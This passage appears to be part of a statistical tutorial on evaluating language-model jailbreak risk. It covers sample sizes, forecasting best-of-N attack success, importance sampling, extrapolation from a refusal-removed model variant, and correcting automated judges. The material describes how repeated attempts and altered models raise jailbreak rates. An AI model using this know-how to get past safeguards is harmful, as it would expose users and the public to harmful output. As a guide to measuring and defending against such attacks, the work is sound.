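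Small differences take many more prompts to detect, since halving δ quadruples *n*. In one example, Miller calculates that detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions, even without run-to-run noise. He uses a variance of 1/9, but the assumptions he states give 1/12, which lowers the number to 727. The formula relies on the normal approximation, which Bowyer and colleagues criticise for small datasets. Simulation is safer for small datasets, and it can handle families of prompts or several comparisons at once.

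An evaluator with suitable records can resample them instead of inventing probabilities. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to find how many items and human raters a comparison of two models needs. One of its datasets has 350 conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. Another has 107,620 social media comments, which raters labelled in batches of 20.

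Items and raters were drawn with replacement to build datasets of many sizes, some much larger than the originals. Each simulated comparison had one model whose responses followed the human ratings and another with a set share of its responses altered at random. The two models' responses were then mixed to simulate no difference between them. The aim was to find the smallest budget, defined as the number of items times the number of ratings per item, at which the real difference was significant with p below 0.05.

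With 30% of responses altered, 500 ratings of the comments appeared to be enough to detect the difference in accuracy if the simulation drew raters separately for each comment. It took 2,500 once the simulation kept track of which raters had labelled each batch. A strict rater affects every item in a batch, so those ratings are not independent. The same problem arises in a jailbreak test if two people judge all the responses, because adding prompts does not average out each judge's personal standard.

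The best balance of items and raters also depended on the metric. For the safety conversations, accuracy required a total of 5,000 ratings. Metrics that compare the whole distribution of ratings required only 1,000, but with 40 to 100 raters per item.

Oversampling is legitimate here because it is used to choose a budget, and the comparison itself would still need real ratings. But the original data limit how good the plan can be. In one case, the smallest sufficient budget was 50,000 ratings with one per item, which means drawing each of the 350 conversations about 143 times on average. The result depends on the assumption that 50,000 new conversations would be no more varied than those 350.

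### Effects taken from a small pilot

Step 1 of the simulation requires an assumed difference, and taking it from a small pilot can lead to far too few trials. If the running example is the pilot and the true rates match its observed rates, which differ by 25 points, about 60 trials per system would give Fisher's exact test 80% power. But the pilot data are also quite consistent with true rates of 45% and 35%. In that case, 60 trials per system would detect the difference only about one time in six, and the evaluator would need nearly 400 per system for 80% power.

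The error is usually an overestimate, because teams are more likely to follow up a pilot that shows a large effect. With true rates of 45% and 35% and 20 trials per system, the observed gap usually has to be about 30 points to reach significance. A team that continues only after a significant pilot would therefore plan for roughly three times the true difference.

Some researchers also calculate a finished experiment's power by assuming that the true effect equals the observed one. This "observed power" adds no information to the p-value, which determines it. For a z-test, a p-value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50%. The running example's z of 1.69 corresponds to 39%, whatever the true difference is.

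The evaluator should plan the trial to detect the smallest difference that would change a decision. A pilot can help estimate the variances, as Miller suggests doing with earlier data, but it needs at least two runs per item to separate the variance between items from the variance between runs. Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to estimate ρ on the other half, with an average error of about 0.1. With all five runs, the error was 0.08. A pilot of 20 prompts would be even less precise, so the evaluator should repeat the power simulation for several plausible values of ρ.

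### How many trials a clean result needs

The number of trials needed to show that a harmful output is rare depends on how rare it must be. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses "false certification" to mean that a system with a given harm rate produces no harmful output in the whole test. If the harm rate is 1%, 299 independent trials are needed to bring the probability of false certification below 5%, by the same formula as for the 20 refusals in a row.

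| True harm rate | Independent trials for under 5% false certification | Chance of a clean result with 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

The number of trials is about three divided by the harm rate, so it grows tenfold each time the harm becomes ten times rarer. The 520 prompts of AdvBench are enough for a rate of 1% but far too few for 0.1%. (The 368 trials mentioned earlier for a limit of 1% come from a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5% error on that side.)

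If one jailbreak succeeds, an evaluator needs more independent trials, 473 in total, to show with the same confidence that the rate of harmful outputs is below 1%. The plan should state in advance what the evaluator will do in that case, because extending the test until the result looks good enough would invalidate the error rate.

Repeated runs do not replace independent prompts here either. Suppose one prompt in ten always jailbreaks the system and the others never do. An evaluation with 20 prompts would miss all the dangerous ones 12% of the time, whether it ran each prompt once or 50 times. Repeated runs do help find prompts that succeed only occasionally. If a prompt produces the harmful output 5% of the time, 50 runs have a 92% chance of revealing it.

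Kaur argues that when a human expert adapts each attempt to the previous response, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes 100 attempts. An independent repetition would start again with another operator or random seed and no shared information. But one campaign can provide as much evidence as many fixed prompts if it distinguishes well between safe and unsafe systems. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign reduces the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. Getting the same evidence from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 trials with no harmful responses if the harm rates to distinguish were 0.1% and 0.05%.

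Comparing two low rates takes more trials than putting an upper limit on one. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 4,670 prompts per system to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power in a two-sided test. For the rarest harms, even a very large test that finds no harm is weak evidence. If *p* is below about 0.0014%, finding no harm in 100,000 independent trials cannot halve the odds that the harm rate is *p* instead of *p*/2. Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for such harms instead of building ever larger benchmarks.

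## Forecasts from small samples checked against larger runs

An attacker whose first attempt fails can try again, so a developer who has made 100 attempts on each harmful query may want to know for how many queries at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed. Here each query is an item and each attempt is a trial. The standard unbiased estimate counts the ways of choosing *N* of the recorded attempts, so *N* cannot exceed 100. A forecast for 1,000 attempts therefore requires an assumption about how the success probability varies between queries. Researchers can check the forecast by making the 1,000 attempts.

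The attack success rate within *N* attempts, written ASR@*N*, is the share of queries on which at least one of *N* attempts succeeds. Rankings of attack methods at *N* = 1 may not hold for larger *N*. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one comparison in which the method that did worse with a single attempt had the higher ASR by *N* = 15.

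### SABER step by step

Feng and colleagues call their forecasting method SABER. It works as follows.

1. Each query has its own probability θ that an attempt succeeds, and attempts on the same query are independent. All *N* attempts then fail with probability (1 − θ)^*N*.
2. Across queries, θ follows a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1). With a small α, many queries have a success probability close to zero.
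3. For a query with *k* successes in *n* attempts, the likelihood is B(*k* + α, *n* − *k* + β) / B(α, β), apart from a factor that does not involve α or β. B is the beta function. The evaluator multiplies these likelihoods over all queries and finds the α and β that make the product largest.
4. Averaging (1 − θ)^*N* over the fitted distribution gives the share of queries that survive *N* attempts. For large *N*, it is approximately Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × *N*^(−α), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.
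5. The constant in front of *N*^(−α) is the same at *n* and at *N*, so the evaluator can replace it with the share that survived the *n* real attempts. This gives the "anchored" estimate:

ASR@*N* = 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α.

Suppose 30% of queries survive 100 attempts and α is 0.5. Ten times as many attempts divide the surviving share by √10, so 9.5% should survive 1,000 attempts and the forecast is 90.5%. The surviving share falls faster when α is larger. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

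Step 3 needs repeated attempts on each query. With one attempt per query, the likelihood depends only on the average success rate, α/(α + β), so the results can't show how success rates differ between queries. For example, System A's 9 jailbreaks in 20 single trials are equally consistent with nine prompts always succeeding and the others never succeeding, and with every prompt having a 45% chance of success. The share of prompts that succeed within ten attempts would be 45% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

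### The test against 1,000 attempts

Feng and colleagues used 159 queries from HarmBench and tested 12 combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two automated judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 real attempts per query, which gave an accurate value of ASR@1000. They then randomly drew 100 of each query's attempts, made a forecast from those, and repeated this five times.

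The forecasts had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a baseline. The 1.66 figure is in the abstract of the paper's February 2026 version and matches the average of the 12 results in its main table. However, the introduction gives 1.25, and a passage about one of the charts gives 1.8 against 9.4 for what appears to be the same setting.

The baseline is weak because it takes each query's observed rate, *k*/*n*, as its true probability. A query with no success in 100 attempts therefore gets a forecast of zero for any number of attempts. Earlier researchers had used a stronger method, fitting a straight line to the success curve on logarithmic scales. Feng and colleagues found the anchored estimate more accurate than that method too.

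The test is still much stronger evidence than replicating completed clinical trials from half their patients, because the 100 attempts were only 1% of the run used to check the forecast.

The method also worked with fewer attempts. The table shows the average error for different ways of dividing roughly the same number of attempts.

| Queries | Attempts per query | Total attempts | Mean absolute error |
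|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 8,000 | 2.3 points |
| 80 | 100 | 8,000 | 2.2 points |
| 159 | 50 | 7,950 | 2.2 points |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 3.5 points |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 3.0 points |
| 159 | 5 | 795 | 3.4 points |

With 800 attempts, an error of about three points is good for a forecast of this kind. But nine of the 12 forecasts in the main test were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to forecast too low, which is more dangerous than forecasting too high when a developer is deciding whether a system is safe to release.

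They also calculate a confidence interval by putting the upper and lower limits for α into the anchored formula. In the worst of the 12 combinations, the average forecast was 82.5% and the true value was 88.6%. With the fitted values for that combination, the formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 85%, which excludes the true value. The interval allows for error in estimating α, but not for the possibility that the success probabilities don't follow a beta distribution.

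### Queries that never fail

The forecast is weakest for queries with no recorded success. A query with a success probability of 0.001 has a 90% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), so 100 refusals barely help to distinguish it from a query that can never succeed. With no successes in 100 attempts, the Clopper-Pearson interval extends up to 3.6%. Yet the query with a success probability of 0.001 has a 63% chance of producing a jailbreak within 1,000 attempts, compared with zero for a query that can never succeed.

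SABER distinguishes between the two by the shape of the beta curve, which it fits mainly to queries that did produce successes. The curve doesn't allow for queries that never produce one, so the forecast always approaches 100% as *N* grows.

The fitted values for the worst combination, α = 0.31 and β = 2.10, imply that about 16% of queries have a success probability below 0.001. The last column below assumes that this probability is zero for those queries and leaves the rest of the curve unchanged.

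| Attempts per query | ASR from the beta curve | ASR if queries below 0.001 never fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| 1,000 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| 10,000 | 93.1% | 84.3% |
| 100,000 | 96.6% | 84.3% |

After 100 attempts on each of the 159 queries, the two versions predict numbers of jailbroken queries that differ by about half a query, which is too little for any statistical test to distinguish them. By 10,000 attempts, their forecasts differ by nearly nine points.

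In the larger run, the real rate within 1,000 attempts was 88.6%, above the 84.3% ceiling in the last column, so the share of never-failing queries cannot have been as high as 16%. But a good forecast at 1,000 attempts is weak support for one at 100,000, because the two versions differ by only three percentage points at 1,000.

Feng and colleagues suggest an extension for queries that never fail. If π is their share, the formula becomes

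ASR@*N* = (1 − π) × (1 − Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × *N*^(−α)),

and the rate levels off at 1 − π. Their main tests use the version without π. Estimating π from 100 attempts per query runs into the problem just described, so an evaluator would do better to repeat the forecast for several values of π and report the range.

The beta curve can also fit badly when there is plenty of data. In Feng and colleagues' own checks, nine of the 12 combinations were consistent with it, one was borderline and two failed. They attribute the poor fits to an unusual number of queries that almost always or almost never succeeded. Another study, from July 2026, found that a single beta curve did not fit its data. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of beta curves to evaluations with few trials, which allows for separate groups of easy and hard items. A mixture can follow the observed counts more closely, but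 it provides no more information than a single curve about probabilities far below 1/*n*.

The same model gives a forecast for a single query. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) uses it for 57 mathematics problems, some of which a model may not have solved in any of its short attempts. After *u* successes in *m* attempts, the probability of at least one success in *M* further attempts is

1 − B(α + *u*, β + *m* − *u* + *M*) / B(α + *u*, β + *m* − *u*).

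With the fitted values above, a query that survived 100 attempts has a 52% chance of not surviving the next 1,000. This is more sensible than the baseline's forecast of zero. But the estimate is based mostly on how the other queries behaved, so it depends on the assumption that this query is similar to them. Taking α and β from earlier evaluations would extend that assumption to other datasets.

Judge errors also make forecasts harder to check. If a judge wrongly marks one in 1,000 harmless responses as harmful, and does so independently each time, it will record at least one false jailbreak within 1,000 attempts on 63% of queries that never produce a harmful response. SABER forecasts the successes that the judge records, so it would predict these errors along with the real jailbreaks. A larger run with the same judge would include the same kind of errors and appear to confirm the forecast.

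### Importance sampling

Another approach to rare failures is to collect new runs where failures are common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing how many failures a single run per query can miss. They gave five small models 313 harmful queries without any jailbreak. When each model gave its most predictable answer, 0.3% to 16.6% of queries led to a harmful response, depending on the model. With 10,000 random responses per query, 17.9% to 99.5% of queries led to at least one harmful response.

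Sampling 10,000 responses to every query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. The evaluator draws responses from a second model, called the proposal, that produces the harmful output more often, and then corrects for having used the wrong model. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the target model gives response *x* and *q*(*x*) the probability that the proposal does, the response gets the weight

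*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*).

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the harmful responses, divided by the total number of responses drawn. A response that is 1,000 times more likely under the proposal than under the target has a weight of one thousandth. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every harmful response that the target can.

Suppose the target gives a harmful response once in 10,000 runs and the proposal gives one once in 10. Each harmful response then has a weight of 0.001. In 500 draws from the proposal, about 50 are harmful. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 0.0001. The standard error is about 13% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need more than 500,000 runs for the same precision, and in 500 runs it would most likely find no harmful responses.

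The theorem that simulated trials add no information does not apply here because the responses are new and the evaluator computes their weights from the target model itself. This requires access to the probabilities that the target assigns to each token (a word or part of a word). Angell and colleagues' method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, because they built the proposal by altering the target's internal activations. An outside evaluator who can only send queries and read replies cannot use the method.

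The saving in runs was much smaller in practice than in the example. Angell and colleagues report that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. They checked this against 10,000 ordinary responses per query, but left out queries for which those responses contained no harm. The check therefore provides little evidence about the rarest failures, for which the method would be most useful. Some of their estimates, including one of about five in a trillion, are far too small to check with 10,000 responses. Even a query with 10 harmful responses in 10,000 has a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so part of the disagreement between the methods may come from sampling error in the benchmark.

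Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain why the weights can make estimates unreliable when responses are long. The weight of a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound. A 5% difference in the same direction at each of 200 tokens changes the weight by a factor of about 17,000. A few responses can then dominate the estimate. The proposal may also rarely produce some kinds of harmful response that the target gives. Most samples will miss these, so the estimate will be too low and its interval misleadingly narrow, until one turns up with an enormous weight.

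Yang and colleagues trained the proposal to make rare events common while keeping the weights stable. They tested it on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events in one group with probabilities below one in ten million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. With 128 responses per estimate from the smaller of two models, the average 95th-percentile error for events this rare was 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That is accurate enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two systems whose failure rates differ by half. Both models were small, at about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

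Importance sampling estimates the failure probability for one query at a time. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewording sometimes changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, in one case raising it from about one in a million to 19%. A more precise estimate for the original wording does not reduce this variation.

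### Extrapolation from a less safe variant

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a second model, but they extrapolate from a trend instead of using weights. They took Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a variant of it with the tendency to refuse removed. At each step they blended the two models' scores for the next token, which let them move gradually from the variant to the original. They measured how often the blended model complied with a harmful request at several blends where compliance was still common. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly along a straight line as the blend approached the original model, so they extended the line to estimate that model's compliance rate.

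For example, if compliance is 10% when the original model makes up 70% of the blend, 1% at 80% and 0.1% at 90%, the forecast for the original model alone is 0.01%. The evaluator can make this forecast without observing the original model comply.

The reported saving of up to 30 times applies to ranking queries by risk, not to estimating their rates. Pernice and Aranguri selected HarmBench queries with which the model had not complied in 100 runs, and tried to predict which it would comply with at least once in 100,000. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a query with at least one success gets a higher forecast than a query with none. Overstating every rate tenfold would not change the AUROC, so the result is good evidence that the method can rank queries by risk, but weaker evidence that a forecast of 0.01% is close to the true rate.

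Extrapolation also did better than importance sampling in this test. However, Pernice and Aranguri used the variant without refusals directly as the proposal, whereas Angell and colleagues tuned theirs to keep it close to the target. Tuning the proposal this way might have narrowed the gap.

The method requires a suitable variant, and the straight line is an empirical regularity that may not hold elsewhere. Like the beta curve, the line predicts some risk even for a query on which the original model would never fail, because it never reaches zero on a logarithmic scale. The published test covers one model with 4 billion parameters, and a larger model with stronger safeguards might depart from the trend just before its end, where nobody has measured it.

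### The worst of many queries

A developer may be less concerned with the average query than with the most dangerous one among the millions that users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the highest success probability in a large set of queries from a much smaller set. They convert each query's probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

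and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the size of the planned deployment.

On this line, log *p* shrinks by a constant factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of one in a million and the riskiest query in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds. Applying that factor to each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

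Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each substance. When they used 900 queries to forecast the maximum over 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, they came that close 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the maximum in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

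Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a developer can compute from the model without generating any responses. The probability of any useful harmful answer is what matters in practice, but estimating it takes many runs per query. A smaller test of that second probability, with 10,000 queries in total, also gave accurate forecasts. When Jones and colleagues forecast whether the highest probability would exceed 50%, they were right 75% of the time.

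The evaluation queries and the later ones came from the same source in all these experiments. Real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and Jones and colleagues did not study such changes. Their method also does not yet provide an interval for its forecasts, although a line through ten points can change considerably with another sample of queries.

Angell and colleagues later made a similar forecast with their importance sampling estimates. They used a random 30% of the 7,725 reworded queries to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and found good agreement. But nearly every original query had rewordings in both parts, so the test shows that the method can predict results for new wordings of familiar queries. Keeping all rewordings of a query in the same part would have made the test more demanding.

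### What a forecast adds to 20 prompts

Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts on each of system A's 20 prompts, and at least one attempt succeeds on 14 of them. If the fitted curve has α = 0.31 and β = 2.10, SABER forecasts that 1,000 attempts per prompt would produce at least one success on 85% of prompts. The interval formula gives a range of about 77% to 91%, but the approximation behind it is unreliable with so few prompts.

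This interval treats the observed 14 in 20 as exact, which is reasonable only for these 20 prompts. For other prompts of the same kind, the Wilson interval for the share with at least one success in 100 attempts runs from 48% to 85%. The starting point of the forecast for 1,000 attempts is at least that uncertain, even before adding any uncertainty about α or the beta curve.

An evaluator who makes 2,000 attempts and forecasts the result of 20,000 still has data from only 2,000. Importance sampling may estimate the risk on one prompt as precisely as ten times as many ordinary runs would, and extrapolation from a variant may identify which prompts to test with that many runs. With either method, a test of whether system A is more vulnerable than system B on prompts of this kind still has only 20 prompts per system.

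## Studies of methods that add outside information

The theorem that simulated trials add no information applies only to data generated from the sample. An evaluator with 20 trusted trials per system can gain statistical power from other sources. The evaluator can use an automated judge to score responses that experts don't have time to read, results from other systems to identify prompts that tend to succeed, and earlier evaluations to estimate what success rate to expect. How much these sources help depends on how well they match the system under test.

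### Correcting an automated judge with a few human labels

Suppose an evaluator runs system A once on each of 500 prompts, and an automated judge scores every response. An expert then scores a random 50 of those responses, with these results.

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: harmful | 17 | 3 |
| Expert: harmless | 6 | 24 |

The expert's labels on 50 responses give an attack success rate of 40%, with a standard error of 6.9 percentage points. The judge marks 225 of the other 450 responses as harmful. Its scores on all 500 give a rate of 49.6%, with a standard error of only 2.2 points, but it flags too many responses. On the 50 that the expert also labeled, its rate is 46%, six points above the expert's.

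Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates this bias from the labelled responses and removes it. If *N* responses have only a judge score and *n* have both scores, the estimate of the mean is

(average judge score on the *N*) + (average of expert minus judge score on the *n*).

Here it is 50% + (40% − 46%) = 44%. The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, provided the evaluator chose the labelled responses at random. Its variance is

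(variance of judge scores)/*N* + (variance of expert minus judge)/*n*,

or 0.250/450 + 0.176/50, which gives a standard error of 6.4 points. This is hardly better than the expert's labels alone.

A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

(average expert score) + λ × (average judge score on the *N* − average judge score on the *n*).

Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, and λ = 1 gives the previous formula. The best weight here is about 0.57, which gives an estimate of 42.3% with a standard error of 5.5 points. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, for yes-or-no scores, no unbiased method has lower variance than this one with the best weight, unless it also uses information about the individual prompts.

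The gain depends on *r*², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the expert's. If *N* now stands for all the responses, including the labelled ones, the *n* labels are worth

*n* / (1 − *r*²(1 − *n*/*N*))

labels without a judge. In the example *r*² is 0.41, so the 50 labels are worth about 79. The table gives the value of 50 labels for other judges.

| *r*² | Judge scores 500 responses | Judge scores unlimited responses |
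|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61 | 63 |
| 0.4 | 78 | 83 |
| 0.6 | 109 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 179 | 250 |

Unless the judge is very good, scoring more than a few hundred responses adds little, because the 50 labels still limit how precisely the evaluator can estimate the judge's bias.

Prediction-powered inference saves expert labour, but the 450 extra responses still have to come from real runs of system A. An evaluator whose 20 trials all have expert labels gains nothing until the system has answered more prompts. Simulated outcomes can't replace those runs, because they are uncorrelated with the system's response to any particular new prompt. Arawjo makes a similar point about simulated survey participants. If a language model gives the same prediction for everyone in an experimental group, the corrected estimate is no more precise than the ordinary one.

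### False positives from uncorrected judge scores

Researchers often check that a judge agrees well with people and then run significance tests on its raw scores. These tests can be badly misleading if the judge's error rates differ even slightly between two systems. Suppose systems A and B both produce harmful output on 40% of prompts. The judge catches every harmful response, but it also flags 5% of A's harmless responses and 15% of B's, perhaps because B explains its refusals at greater length. The judge will then flag about 43% of A's responses and 49% of B's.

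A test on these scores finds a significant difference about 48% of the time with 500 responses per system, and almost always with 5,000. Yet the judge is right on 94% of responses, and its Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) is 0.88, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect".

Higher agreement can come with more false positives. In Arawjo's simulations of rating scales from 1 to 5, for many agreement measures, the false positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. This is probably because a judge with less random error agrees better with people, but the lower noise also makes any systematic bias easier for a test to detect. For yes-or-no scores, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but a kappa of 0.81 could still come with a false positive rate of about 37%.

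Arawjo built the correction into nine standard tests, including *t*-tests and rank-based tests for paired and separate groups. He ran each test 200 times on each of 2,046 simulated scenarios with no true difference, and false positive rates stayed close to 5% even when several judge biases acted together. For yes-or-no outcomes such as jailbreaks, he validated only Welch's *t*-test and the paired *t*-test.

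Arawjo also applied the correction to real scores for 860 essays on four topics. Trained raters' scores for the full set showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). The average score from six language models agreed fairly well with the raters' scores on 30 randomly chosen essays per topic (kappa = 0.66), but a test on the raw model scores found a significant difference between topics (p of about 0.0002). The corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random choices of essays to label, the corrected test found a difference in 5% of them.

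The correction requires labels from every system in the comparison. An older method, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, can tempt evaluators to skip this. It first estimates the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful responses it flags) and specificity (the share of harmless ones it passes). In the first example these are 17/20 and 24/30, and the corrected rate is

(0.50 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.80 − 1) = 46%.

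The standard error is about 9 points, larger than it would be using the expert's labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimator always has a higher variance than prediction-powered inference in large samples.

A judge's sensitivity and specificity can change with the system being graded, so values measured on one system may not be valid for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Using the same calibration for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was the worse one.

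### How much a judge can save

The savings in labels are limited when the tested system makes few mistakes. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the system succeeds, *r*² cannot exceed 0.5. Using the judge then improves precision by at most as much as doubling the number of labels would, however many responses it scores.

In a safety test, success means a harmless response. Suppose a system gives 100 harmful responses in 10,000, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. Even if the judge catches every harmful response, it also flags 100 harmless ones, so half of its flags are wrong. *r*² is then 0.495, and the judge slightly less than doubles the value of the labels. A judge with half as many mistakes could at most quadruple it. For a system with an attack success rate of 0.1%, a judge must therefore be wrong less than once in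 1,000 responses to more than double the value of the labels.

This limit doesn't apply when harmful output is common. In the example with 50 labels, about 40% of responses are harmful and the judge is wrong on 18%, but the gain is still only a factor of 1.6. Dorner and colleagues found similarly modest gains on a multiple-choice test and a chatbot benchmark. With yes-or-no judgments, the gain was more than twofold only when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one. They note that larger savings are possible where judging is much easier than the task, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised judge.

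### Too few labels for the correction

Arawjo quotes a finding by Eyre and Madras that, with very few labels, the method can do worse than ordinary statistics on the labels alone. In theory the best λ never increases the variance, but the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same few labels.

A small labelled set may also contain no disagreements between the judge and the expert. A judge that is wrong on 10% of responses has a 21% chance of agreeing with the expert on every response in a set of 15, and the standard correction would then assume it makes no errors. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements to the labelled set, one in each direction, and disclosing them. This has the same purpose as the additions in the Wilson interval. The problem is worse for rare harms. If 2% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of including none, in which case it can't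 be used to estimate how often the judge misses harm.

Arawjo's software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 labels, and he recommends at least 30 for each system. He considers a judge worthwhile if *r*² is at least 0.4 and not worth using if it is below 0.2. Evaluators should refine the judge's instructions on data other than the labelled responses, since a judge adjusted to those responses will look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere.

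In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept some bias in exchange for more stable estimates. They use the labels to set plausible ranges for the judge's error rates, then estimate those rates and the system's failure rate together, keeping the error rates within the ranges. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. A version that estimates separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. However, the true error rates can lie outside the ranges, so the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

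### Results of other systems on the same prompts

Many evaluations reuse prompts that researchers have already run on other systems. Researchers can use those earlier results to see which prompts usually succeed, which they can't learn from the 20 trials of a new system. In the running example, if 40% of A's prompts and 30% of B's had jailbroken earlier systems, about 10 points of the observed 25-point gap could be due to the prompts.

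Item response models, which psychologists developed for exams, make such adjustments systematically. A common version gives the probability that system *s* succeeds on item *i* as

1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ᵢ(θₛ − *b*ᵢ))).

Here θₛ is the system's ability and *b*ᵢ is the item's difficulty, as in the mixed models described earlier, and *a*ᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones. In a jailbreak test, θₛ would be the system's vulnerability. The evaluator estimates *a* and *b* from earlier systems' results, runs the new system on a few items to estimate its θ, and uses the model to predict its results on the remaining items.

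Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues popularised this approach for language models in 2024 with *tinyBenchmarks*. They estimated accuracy on MMLU, a test with about 14,000 questions, from 100 selected questions, with an average error of about two percentage points. In 2025 Zhang, Dorner and Hardt compared 11 methods for predicting benchmark scores from fewer items on 19 benchmarks. Taking a random sample of items and fitting a regression to predict the others beat most of the more elaborate methods. But when the model being tested was more accurate than all the earlier ones, none of the existing methods consistently beat the plain average of a random sample. A new method that used the observed results to correct the predictions did beat it, by a modest margin.

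The predictions are reliable only if the items that were hard for earlier systems are mostly hard for the new one too. A new safeguard can break this pattern if it blocks one type of prompt but not another. An evaluator can protect against such errors by choosing the 20 prompts at random from the full set and using the predictions as the judge scores in prediction-powered inference. The formula for the gain is then the same. If the predictions for 500 prompts have an *r*² of 0.3 with the new system's outcomes, 20 trials give an estimate about as precise as 28 trials would without the predictions.

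A system can give different answers to the same prompt, so *r*² cannot exceed the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between prompts. If this correlation is 0.6, as assumed earlier, even knowing the exact jailbreak probability of all 500 prompts would make 20 trials as informative as 47 at most.

Partial pooling shares information between groups of prompts or systems. Suppose A's 20 prompts cover four categories of harm, five prompts each, with 4, 3, 1 and 1 jailbreaks. The observed rate in the first category is 80%, but five trials are too few to trust it. Partial pooling moves each category's rate towards the overall 45%. The category's own result gets the weight

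τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*),

where τ² is the variance of the true rates between categories and σ²/*n* is the sampling variance of one category's rate. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the weight is 0.31 and the estimate for the first category falls from 80% to 56%. This usually reduces the average error over the categories, but it can hide one that really is unusual. Four categories also say little about τ, so the evaluator must mostly assume it. Pooling leaves the overall rate at 45% and doesn't make it more precise.

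### Priors from earlier evaluations

An earlier evaluation of a similar system can supply a prior. System B had 4 jailbreaks in 20 trials, and with a flat prior its 95% credible interval runs from 8.2% to 41.9%. Suppose the evaluator had also tested the previous version of B on 20 prompts of the same kind. If the evaluator considers those trials fully relevant, they add the earlier jailbreaks and refusals to the new ones. If they have doubts, they can count each earlier trial as a fraction of a trial, a method called a power prior.

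| Earlier trials | Posterior mean for B | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (flat prior) | 22.7% | 8.2% to 41.9% |
| 4 jailbreaks in 20, full weight | 21.4% | 10.6% to 34.9% |
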